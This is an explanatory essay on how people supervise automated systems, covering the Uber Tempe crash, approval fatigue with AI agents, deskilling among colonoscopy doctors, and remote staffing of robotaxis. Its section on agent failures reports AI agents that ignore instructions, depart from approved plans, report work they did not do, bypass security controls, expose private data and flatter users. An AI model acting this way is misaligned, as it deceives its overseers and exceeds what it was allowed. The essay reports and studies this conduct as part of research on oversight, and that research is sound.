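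An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

This meets Moray and Inagaki's strict test for complacency, because an optimal monitor of a car still in development would have kept watching the road almost without a break. It was not a vigilance decrement, because Vasquez was not trying to watch. Vasquez had also been complacent on an earlier lap of the same route, looking down for 26.5 seconds without a pause on the stretch where the crash later happened, even though nothing came of it that time.

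The Uber operator had some reason to feel safe. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had sounded an alert that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. An operator who has learned to expect an alert when the software fails may stop watching for failures that don't trigger one.

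Uber had also removed much of what might have kept Vasquez attentive. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Vasquez had started her training as the second person and switched to working alone that October. A camera inside the car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. The investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

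The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It said the contributing causes were Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Arizona's lax supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there.

### Who took the blame

The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, and found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Prosecutors did charge the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised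 probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names the position of someone who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility, protecting the technological system. This can happen by accident or on purpose.

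Some of the Tempe case fits. Uber's engineers decided that the car would not brake hard in an emergency, its managers decided that one person was enough, and its supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. Vasquez controlled none of this, yet she went to court. Uber also had good reason to expect inattention, because it had caught 18 operators with their phones.

But Elish defines the concept by the person's limited control over the system, and Vasquez could have stopped the car with her foot. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had at least two seconds to respond, which weakens that defence. Vasquez had also chosen to put on a television show, so her inattention was not a lapse in an honest attempt to watch the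 road. A driver who watched the road for hours, let her mind wander as Schooler and Casner's pilots did, and then missed Herzberg would be a much clearer example of the concept.

The better conclusion is that Vasquez deserved some blame but bore too large a share of it. The NTSB found that several parties contributed to the crash, but that finding is hard to apply in criminal law, where prosecutors need a particular defendant and a particular offence. Vasquez's negligence was on video, while Uber's was spread over many decisions by many people. If this is typical, companies have too little incentive to prevent inattention in the people who supervise their automated systems.

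### Approving without reading

An AI agent often stops to ask for permission, so its supervisor does not have to notice unprompted that a decision is needed. These requests do not solve the problem of attention, because they lead to approval fatigue, which Mitchell and colleagues trace to users approving one prompt after another to keep the agent going. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as relying on the agent's plan to predict what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

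The best measurement so far is the 97% acceptance rate among Claude Code's users. Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here too, because a perfectly careful reviewer would accept 97% of requests if that many deserved approval. The figure would suggest fatigue if many of the accepted requests turned out to be harmful, or if people had approved them faster than they could read them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that don't get longer when the agent's work becomes more complex.

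Approving without reading can be the sensible choice. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to read a request carefully, one request in 500 is harmful, and a harmful one takes an hour to repair if approved. Reading all 500 takes 2 hours 47 minutes and saves one hour of repair. A reviewer who skips them is not complacent in the strict sense, since reading is worth the time only if at least one request in 180 is harmful. The calculation changes when a mistake could delete a customer's records, but the reviewer often cannot tell which requests could do that without reading them.

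### What helps people stay attentive

The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to send the reviewer fewer, better-chosen requests. If an automatic check could safely let through nine-tenths of the 500 requests, the reviewer would have 50 left to read, one of them harmful. Reading them would take 17 minutes and save an hour. The check would have to be reliable, though, because a harmful request that it let through would never reach a person.

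Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that agents finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that a reviewer can judge related actions as a whole. Anthropic's figures partly support this, since Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single actions. Plans may have been wrong more often, but the difference does show that people do not approve everything an agent proposes.

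Shorter watches are the remedy with the oldest evidence. According to Noyes, Mackworth found that people did better with shorter working periods, breaks and feedback, and also with amphetamines in the short term. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited operators to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a compulsory break after two. Its old rule required a break only after four and a half hours, so the change should reduce ordinary tiredness. But if the vigilance decrement is complete after 35 minutes, an operator who takes a break every two hours spends the last 85 minutes of each stretch at the lowest level of attention. Two operators who swapped seats every half hour would do better, though they would have to stop the car each time.

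Uber also brought back the second person, whose job includes watching the road. The NTSB valued this person both as an extra observer and as a reminder to the driver of what the job was. Nobody has run a controlled comparison, and a single crash five months after Uber removed the second operator is weak evidence that the removal caused it. If two people each miss half of the dangers and their lapses are independent, together they will miss a quarter. But two people who have sat through the same uneventful week in the same car may well relax together. A second person with a different reason to look probably adds more. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues propose that the reviewer should not benefit from having the work approved.

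Cameras can check whether a driver is looking at the road. Uber's new system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. It would almost certainly have caught Vasquez, who repeatedly looked away for that long.

Subtler inattention is harder to measure. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, used an infrared camera to record the direction of a driver's head and compared it with the positions of the vehicles and pedestrians that the car had detected. Seven people took turns playing the safety driver over 25 laps of a route in Sydney. The method rated attention as low on 10 laps and regular on 15, and attention declined as people got used to the car. These ratings are relative, because the software sorted the laps into two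 groups by similarity and would have found a lower group even among seven excellent drivers. The camera also recorded head direction rather than eye movement, and no camera can show whether a person facing the road is thinking about it. The equivalent for AI agents is to time how long a person spends on each review, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. A reviewer who knows about the timer can also wait before clicking.

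Planted faults can show whether a supervisor catches errors, which a camera can't. In the experiments that the National Academies reviewed, people caught a larger share of signals when signals were more frequent, and people who had trained with frequent signals continued to do better after the signals became rare. Someone who oversees an agent could plant known errors in its output and see whether the reviewer finds them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. If one request in 500 is harmful, adding nine planted ones would raise the rate to about one in 50, which might be enough to make careful reading feel worthwhile. Somebody has to create the errors and make sure that none of them does any damage. The method can't be used on public roads, though a simulator could partly replace it.

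Designers have also tried to make displays more engaging. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) had ten people watch a cursor and say which of three moving targets an unseen operator was following with it. They were right 88.3% of the time when they rested a hand on a joystick that moved with the operator's, 86.6% when they had only the screen, and 84.7% when they could see the joystick move but not touch it. Only the difference between touching the joystick and just seeing it move was statistically significant. Each trial lasted 90 seconds, so the experiment is weak evidence about attention over a long shift, but it does suggest that one more thing to look at can get in the way. Schooler and Casner also found that the small tasks that popped up during a flight could make pilots miss events.

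There is better evidence for stronger signals. The National Academies report that people catch more signals when the signals are more intense, last longer (up to about four seconds) or combine sound and image. But even a strong signal has to arrive in time. The Volvo in Tempe had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact. Vasquez had needed three seconds to take over after the alert earlier in the trip, although she might have reacted faster in an emergency. The automatic brakes alone would have prevented the collision in 17 of the 20 simulations.

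## Recognising a fault and stepping in

A supervisor who is paying attention still has to recognise a fault, judge whether the system will recover by itself, and choose whether to wait, correct it, take over or shut it down. A driver may have two or three seconds to do all of this. An engineer looking after a website may have hours, and someone using an AI agent may not find out until the following week that a decision was needed.

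### Noticing that something is odd

People notice a fault when a system does something they did not expect, so they first need to know what to expect. This is harder when a system has several modes, because the same action can mean something different in each. A mode error is doing what would be right in one mode while the system is in another.

In January 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Pilots could set the descent as either an angle or a speed, using the same knob and the same small display. French investigators thought it likely that the crew had meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute, but had set a speed of 3,300 feet a minute instead. The autopilot followed its settings, so there was no malfunction to trigger an alarm.

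Nadine Sarter and David Woods, whose NASA report collected pilots' complaints about their cockpits, use the term "automation surprises" for episodes in which the automation does something the crew did not expect. An autopilot can change mode without a new instruction, for example when it reaches the altitude the crew chose earlier, and a few letters on a display may be the only sign. A crew that misses the change goes on expecting the old behaviour. Minutes may pass before the aircraft does anything strange, and the pilots then have to work out what it is doing while it is still doing it.

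AI agents are difficult to watch for a different reason: the agent usually writes the account of its own work. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts and sorted them into 23 kinds. They left out tasks that were simply too hard for the agent, because they were interested in how agents behaved. In 15% of the failures, the agent kept running without making progress. In 13% it ignored an explicit instruction, in 12% it departed from the expected course, often a plan the user had approved, and in 10% it reported work it had not done. One user later discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise.

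These percentages show what people complain about in public, not how often things go wrong. Most of the posts came from programmers and hobbyists, and someone whose agent made a dull mistake is less likely to write about it. The language model also missed about a third of the failures in 95 posts that two of the researchers labelled by hand, although it was right about nearly everything it flagged.

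Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each person read short scenarios about five of the 23 kinds of failure and rated, from 1 to 5, how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. People generally thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice (the rank correlation was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly reversed rankings). They rated getting round a security control as the most serious on average, at 4.24, followed by exposing private information, at 4.14. Taking a consequential step without asking was also among the serious failures that people expected to miss.

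The ratings of noticeability are guesses, not measurements, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, so this is weak grounds for alarm. The two ratings may not be independent either, because people who think a fault would be hard to spot have reason to call it serious, since it would have longer to do damage.

People who had met a kind of failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than people who thought it plausible but had never met it. They also thought it less serious and were more willing to go on delegating. Experience may well teach people what to look for, but the difference in how easy they thought failures were to notice would appear even if it taught them nothing, because people can only report failures they noticed. A user who never found out that their agent had got round a security control would have answered that it had not happened. For the same reason,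 the low numbers of people who had seen an agent bypass a security control (5 of 17) or expose private information (1 of 14) are not very reassuring.

People also recall failures poorly. Before seeing any scenarios, participants were asked to describe a time when an agent had failed them, and only half described a specific failure of the kind the researchers meant. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, though 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. A supervisor who relies on a general impression of an agent's performance is probably forgetting most of its failures. Some participants had changed their habits after a failure. One now reads the list of changed lines before accepting any work, instead of trusting the agent's summary.

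### Learning where a car will fail

Safety drivers in self-driving cars have to notice a fault and act on it almost at once. Between March and July 2022, Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers who had worked for eight Chinese companies (*Work with AI and Work for AI*, 2023). Their cars could do most city driving alone. Some cars handed control to the driver when they met a situation they could not handle. Others were designed to go into a safe state, for example by pulling over, and let the driver decide whether to step in.

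The drivers had weeks or months of training, but many said it was of little use in an emergency. One had learned from his company that the radar often misses low objects, but when an obstacle suddenly appeared he could not act on this and remembered it only afterwards. Another needed about a year to get to know his car. Each software update made some of this knowledge out of date, and the engineers often gave only a rough idea of what had changed because they did not know where the new version might fail. Drivers therefore found the weak spots by trial and error on public roads, at their own risk.

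Of the 26 drivers, 24 said that supervising the car took more attention than driving it. Few said that their attention faded, and one thought his focus improved as a drive went on. This is hard to reconcile with the vigilance experiments, though city traffic is much more eventful than Mackworth's clock and these drivers usually drove for no more than an hour at a time. They may also have been unwilling to admit to strangers that they sometimes stopped watching, as Chu and colleagues point out.

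### Too early or too late

Engineers learn about a car's faults from recordings of what it did, so if the driver takes over at the first odd movement, they never see what the car would have done next. Some of the companies therefore asked their drivers to be less quick to take over, while others put safety first and told drivers to take over as soon as anything felt wrong. Most drivers did as their company asked in calm conditions, but in an emergency they stopped thinking about the company. Of the 26 drivers, 21 said that in a risky situation they would rather have control themselves, even if the car's decision might be right.

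Chu and colleagues worry about this reliance on instinct, because a wrong intervention can cause an accident. But it is less stubborn than it sounds. Let p be the chance that the car will not recover by itself, and D the damage if it does not. Stepping in costs k, for the lost data and the interruption, and there is a chance r that the takeover itself causes the same damage. Waiting then costs pD on average and stepping in costs k + rD, so the driver should step in when

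p > r + k/D

Suppose a crash is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary takeover, and one takeover in 500 causes a crash. The driver should then take over whenever the chance of a crash is above 0.3%. More than 99% of takeovers made near that threshold would turn out to be unnecessary, but the driver would still have been right to make them. A high count of unnecessary takeovers therefore doesn't by itself show that a company's drivers are nervous.

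Drivers can often wait before deciding whether to take over, which the formula doesn't account for. If a driver needs two seconds to take over and the obstacle is ten seconds away, he can wait several seconds, at almost no risk, to see whether the car corrects itself. If the obstacle is two seconds away, he has no time to wait. A company's request to hold back is therefore reasonable on an empty road and dangerous in traffic. One of the drivers did something similar. When the car behaved strangely and nobody else was around, he occasionally let it carry on to see what it would do.

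A takeover that comes too late may achieve nothing, as in Tempe, where the driver turned the wheel a fiftieth of a second before the impact. Even an alert driver can run out of time. One interviewee said that in some situations nobody could change the outcome.

Drivers also risk blame whether or not they take over. One said that a driver who takes over just before an accident may be held responsible for being involved in it, while a driver who doesn't has failed to do the job. Some companies took full responsibility for a collision if the driver had not touched the controls, which gave drivers a reason not to intervene when it was most needed. The drivers who discussed this rule said they would grab the wheel anyway, though one added that he could not speak for his colleagues.

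Someone who steps in too early when using an AI agent loses work that might have come right, but waiting too long means throwing away hours of work. Because there is rarely an emergency, it is easy to keep letting the agent run a little longer. To avoid this, one of Mittal and colleagues' participants now sets limits on time and the number of attempts beforehand, and stops the agent if it repeats itself without making progress.

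### Fault-catching that nobody sees

Engineers who run large websites usually have more time than a driver, but they often cannot tell whether anything is wrong or what their intervention will do. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* describes a workshop held in New York in March 2017, during a snowstorm of that name, where about 20 people went through three software breakdowns in detail. The group included researchers from Ohio State University and engineers from Etsy, IBM and IEX.

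One of the breakdowns began when someone tried to set up a single test server. The instructions for building it also applied to several hundred other machines, and an automatic process that ran every ten minutes began to install a new version of the web server software on them. The new version did not start. As more machines dropped out, the engineers had to work out how many they could lose while they looked for the cause. Restarting the software worked, but clearing up all the effects took several hours. The site had stayed up partly because the automatic updating was broken on a few machines, which kept running the old version.

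In another case, a normally reliable system started so slowly that the simplest command took minutes. Switching to a backup server seemed to fix the problem until the backup slowed down too. The cause was a downstream program that had stopped processing log messages reliably. On its own this would have done little harm, but the main server was also running a tool that recorded every command the engineers typed. The tool held up each command, including those they used to look for the fault, while it tried to write to the blocked log.

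SNAFUcatchers describe the judgement this work requires. Some disturbances, such as a brief burst of traffic, pass by themselves, while others need new code or an immediate restart. A large system's performance varies so much from moment to moment that an engineer may not know whether there is a fault. Reacting to every fluctuation wastes time, but waiting may let the damage spread. The engineers thought that acting was much riskier when they did not know the cause. In the formula above, r is large while they are guessing, but p may be growing too.

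When this work succeeds, other people see little of it. David Woods and John Allspaw, introducing an issue of ACM Queue in 2019, wrote that catching faults can be "invisible to distant perspectives" and sometimes happens entirely out of the organisation's view. Successful decisions can even look like mistakes. If a manager delays opening for business because the system may be in a bad state, the business certainly loses money, but nobody can show that the delay prevented a disaster. Safety drivers have the same difficulty defending their takeovers.

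The workshop also produced a much bolder claim, that most such platforms would stop working within weeks, and all of them within a year, without constant effort from engineers. This is the judgement of experienced people, and no company is likely to test it. The three cases are weak evidence for it, because the companies chose them and the engineers contained all three. But they do show that counting outages is a poor way to measure how much supervision a system needs.

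### What the word "glitch" hides

In the third breakdown, a service that hundreds of teams in one company used every day to build and test their software became unresponsive. The engineers deleted some stalled machines, then shut down all the running ones and restarted the service. It looked stable until users reported that their work was not restarting. Another restart seemed to solve the problem, but the original alert soon came back. The fault was in a message system that an outside supplier ran for them. The supplier assured them that nothing was wrong with it, and the trouble ended only when the engineers moved to a new copy.

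A fault is over only if the conditions that produced it have gone. Anyone who had seen only one of the restarts could have called the episode a glitch, which suggests that the fault is over, but in all three breakdowns the weaknesses had been in the systems for weeks or months before something ordinary set them off. Restarting a system removes the symptom and may also wipe out the evidence. After a recovery, it is better for a supervisor to ask what would have to happen for the same thing to occur again. One of Chu and colleagues' drivers could have answered exactly, because his car made the same mistake whenever it approached a particular intersection, and he had reported it several times.

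Some faults keep affecting the same groups of people. In *More than a Glitch* (2023), the data journalist Meredith Broussard argues that "glitch" suggests a brief, easily fixed fault, so it is the wrong word for technology that works badly for people because of their race, gender or disability. Such faults come from the data and assumptions built into the system, and they will continue until somebody changes them.

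A supervisor can easily miss a fault that affects one group more than others. Suppose a shop uses a camera to check customers' ages. It wrongly rejects 10% of customers from one group, who make up a twentieth of the shop's trade, and 1% of everyone else. An assistant who oversees 100 customers a day sees one or two rejections, which look like random glitches and take a few seconds each to clear. After 20 days there have been about 29, ten of them from the smaller group. If the errors were spread evenly, only one or two would be. Nobody will see this pattern unless somebody has recorded who was rejected. But a customer in the smaller group who shops once a week is wrongly rejected about five times a year, compared with about once every two years for anyone else.

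The assistant in this example did the job perfectly, correcting every mistake on the spot. But quick corrections help to hide the fault, because they keep each case too small to mention.

### Losing the skill to step in

The chance r that an intervention goes wrong depends partly on the supervisor's skill. If one takeover in 50 causes a crash, instead of one in 500, the driver in the earlier example should wait until the chance of a crash reaches about one in 48. A supervisor who is out of practice is right to step in less often, but is still worse off than one who is in practice. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that people who only watch would lose their skills. Some recent medical studies have tested this directly.

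During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools now mark suspected growths on the screen. If a tool misses one, no mark appears, so the doctor can catch that fault only by finding the growth unaided.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 and then, as part of a trial, used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. This was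 a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Poland also suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have found less just because they were tired or hurried. He also doubted that people with nearly 28 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

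The examinations with AI partly support the same conclusion. In the later period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. If the tool helped and the doctors' own ability had not changed, the figure should have risen. Either something else, such as the workload, lowered detection whether or not doctors used the tool, or the tool made up for only part of the ability they had lost. The data cannot separate these explanations. Budzyń and colleagues did not record how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped.

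It is also somewhat unclear how much the fall mattered to patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was nearly the same before and after, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. But they are rare enough that a real change could have gone undetected.

Norwegian researchers looked for the same effect and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before they had the tool, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% may mean that they learned something, but it was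 not significant once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 experienced |
| What they counted | Patients with an adenoma of any size | Patients with a polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When they tested unaided skill | On days without AI, while still using it on other days | After the AI had gone |
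| Experienced doctors, before | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Experienced doctors, after | 22.4% | 27.2% |

The results do not necessarily conflict. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any effect on their habits would have been at its strongest, and suggest that it may wear off once the tool has gone. The tool had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so perhaps they never relied on it and had little to lose. The trial also cannot rule out a loss, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

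A change in a supervisor's habits may matter as much as a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps for them. A doctor who has begun to wait for the marks will miss whatever the tool misses, however good their eyesight and training. The Polish figures may be a sign of this, since a doctor used to waiting for marks may search less thoroughly on days without them.

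In a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected to the word "deskilling". They prefer "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors get less practice at what a tool does reliably and pay more attention to other things, such as checking that they have seen the whole surface of the bowel. They think this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that people need when the tool fails. Their argument depends mostly on that condition, because a doctor needs to be able to detect polyps when the tool misses one. They propose regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

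In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. They also cited research on airline pilots, whose manual skills had suffered from heavy use of automation. Mori has since told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Practice without the tool is the obvious remedy to try, but neither colonoscopy study tested whether it restores a lost skill. The Polish doctors already worked without the tool on some days, and on those days they found adenomas in fewer patients than they had before the tool was introduced.

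## Supervising several systems at once

Uber's test cars in Tempe each carried an operator, so even perfect software would have saved nothing on drivers' wages. The saving starts when one person supervises several machines. If each machine does one person's work, giving each supervisor n machines saves 1 − 1/n of the labour, which is half with two machines, two-thirds with three, 90% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Most of the saving comes from the first few machines, but a firm with ten machines per supervisor may still want a hundred, because that would cut its supervisors' wages by 90%.

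### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of systems that one person can supervise at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot goes on working acceptably after a person last attended to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to set it right. The formula is

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

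Suppose a hospital's delivery robots each run for 27 minutes and then need 3 minutes of help, perhaps because someone has left a bed across the corridor. Each robot takes up a tenth of the helper's time, so one helper can look after ten robots, a fan-out of (27 + 3)/3 = 10. A vehicle that someone steers remotely has a neglect time close to zero and a fan-out of one, so it still needs its own driver.

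A higher fan-out doesn't always get more work done. If the hospital halved the robots' speed, they might run for 54 minutes between problems, and the fan-out would rise to 19. But those 19 slow robots would deliver the same amount of linen as the ten fast ones.

The supervisor also affects both neglect time and interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich noticed that users often stepped in before a robot had detected any problem, for example when they saw it heading for a dead end, and that people who distrust a robot step in sooner. A helper who attends to each robot after 12 minutes instead of 27 has a fan-out of five. Interaction time tends to grow with the number of robots, because the helper has to remember what each one was doing. One extra minute spent on this lowers the hospital's fan-out from ten to just under eight. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report in *Fan-Out Revisited* that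 their proposed model is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time.

### What waiting does to the numbers

Ten robots fit one helper only if each breaks down just as the helper finishes with the one before. Suppose instead that calls come at random, that the length of each run and each repair also varies at random around the same averages, and that the helper takes calls in order. Let r be the ratio of help to running time, 3/27 or 1/9. A standard result from the theory of queues gives the share of time in which no robot needs help:

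P₀ = 1 / Σ [10!/(10 − n)!] rⁿ, summing over n from 0 to 10

This comes to about 0.17, so the helper is busy 83% of the time. That is 50 minutes of help an hour, enough for 16 to 17 repairs. Each repair gives 27 minutes of running, for a total of about 450 robot-minutes, the output of 7.5 robots running without a break. The other 2.5 are stopped, whereas only 1.0 would be stopped if help always came at once. A robot that calls for help is stopped for nine minutes on average, six of them spent waiting.

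The table shows what happens with other numbers of robots.

| Robots per helper | Helper busy | Robots running | Robots standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 83% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 9.0 | 11.0 |

One helper can keep at most nine robots running, however many the hospital buys. Going from ten robots to twenty adds only 1.5 running robots. Olsen and Goodrich expected a plateau like this, and one of their methods for measuring fan-out is to add robots until performance stops improving.

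The formula's answer is therefore too optimistic for planning the hospital's staffing. A manager who counted on ten robots to do the work of nine porters gets the work of seven and a half, and still has to pay the helper. The best ratio also depends on the price of the robots and the urgency of their loads. If robots are cheap and the linen isn't urgent, fifteen to a helper may be sensible. If they carry blood samples, five may be too many. Hiring a second helper for the same ten robots would cut the number standing still from 2.5 to 1.2, but each helper would be idle half the time.

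Fewer robots stand still when helpers share them. If two helpers each look after ten robots, an average of five of the twenty will be standing still. If both helpers answer calls from all twenty, the average falls to 4.2, because one can take a call while the other is busy.

All of this assumes that a robot in trouble stops and calls the helper. If robots carried on and delivered meals to the wrong ward, the helper would also have to check on them at intervals, as the supervisor of the invoice agent does, and could look after fewer of them.

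### Advising a robotaxi and driving it

Robotaxi companies depend on the same arithmetic but publish little of the data it requires. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven makers of self-driving vehicles how they use remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often those staff step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

They were more open about what the staff do. Nearly all of them advise the vehicle rather than drive it. Aurora (2026) told Markey that its truck acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely, and that if nobody answers a call, the truck should still be able to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. According to Waymo's reply, a car calls an agent when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently continue alone. The agent may only have to check whether the cabin is empty or clean, or suggest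 a path round an obstacle. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the agent is then free to help another car. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the ambiguity before the agent replies. A more senior team, all in the United States, deals with collisions and the police.

Tesla allows its remote staff to drive its cars, though in its letter it calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. The limit makes sense given the delay between the car and the operator. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour and about four metres at 30. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles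 per hour, but had never used it outside training.

Advice can still do harm. The same report cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Waymo says its software can reject bad suggestions, but it didn't in this case. An agent who joins a scene for a few seconds has much less context than Bainbridge's operators, who came in early to get a feel for the plant. That lack of context may be one drawback of a high fan-out, although we can't tell from one case how often it leads to errors.

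### How many cars per person

Waymo reports about 70 agents on duty for roughly 3,000 vehicles, which is the best public figure for this ratio. The website Human Progress takes it as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, and compares it with China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars before loosening the rule.

The figure rules out remote control. Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week at the time. Seventy agents on duty round the clock work 11,760 hours a week between them, or about 106 seconds for each ride, and no one could drive a ten-mile trip in that time. But the agents could still be answering three 30-second calls per ride, so the figure doesn't show that calls are rare.

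So the ratio alone cannot settle how independent the cars are. Knowing how often they ask for help could, but the companies withhold that number. Waymo says disclosing it would help competitors. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* quotes Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, as saying that disclosure "would make it clear how not-capable these systems really are". The companies may have both motives. Waymo does say that requests per mile have fallen materially. Motional, another of the seven, said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. Those figures show a change in what its cars ask about, but not whether they ask less often.

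Waymo's fleet has grown since, to 4,488 vehicles in November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). If 70 agents were still on duty, each would cover 64 cars instead of 43, though Waymo told Markey that it would adjust its staffing as the rate of requests changed. Either way, remote staff no longer do most of the labour. Waymo's depots, where people park, charge, clean and repair the cars, have about 70 workers each, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, which is roughly the number of remote agents Waymo has on duty worldwide.

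### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla has been moving from one person per car towards something like Waymo's arrangement. Its robotaxi service in Austin opened in June 2025 with safety monitors, employees who rode in the cars in case something went wrong. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced cars with no monitor aboard. According to Futurism, the news site Electrek then found that Tesla appeared to be sending staff in a second car to follow each robotaxi for the whole trip. That would take as much labour as putting a monitor in each robotaxi.

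The monitors do seem to have gone since then. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that the Austin fleet appeared to be driving fully autonomously. According to Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, summarised in TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), its cars covered more than 3.1 million miles without a driver between 22 January and 18 October. Waymo was covering more than that every week in February. Tesla excluded its San Francisco Bay Area service from the total because the cars there must still carry a safety driver.

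In November Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), which notes that a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Nobody outside Tesla can work out its fan-out from this figure, because the company's letter to Markey names two remote centres, in Austin and Palo Alto, but doesn't give the number of people in them.

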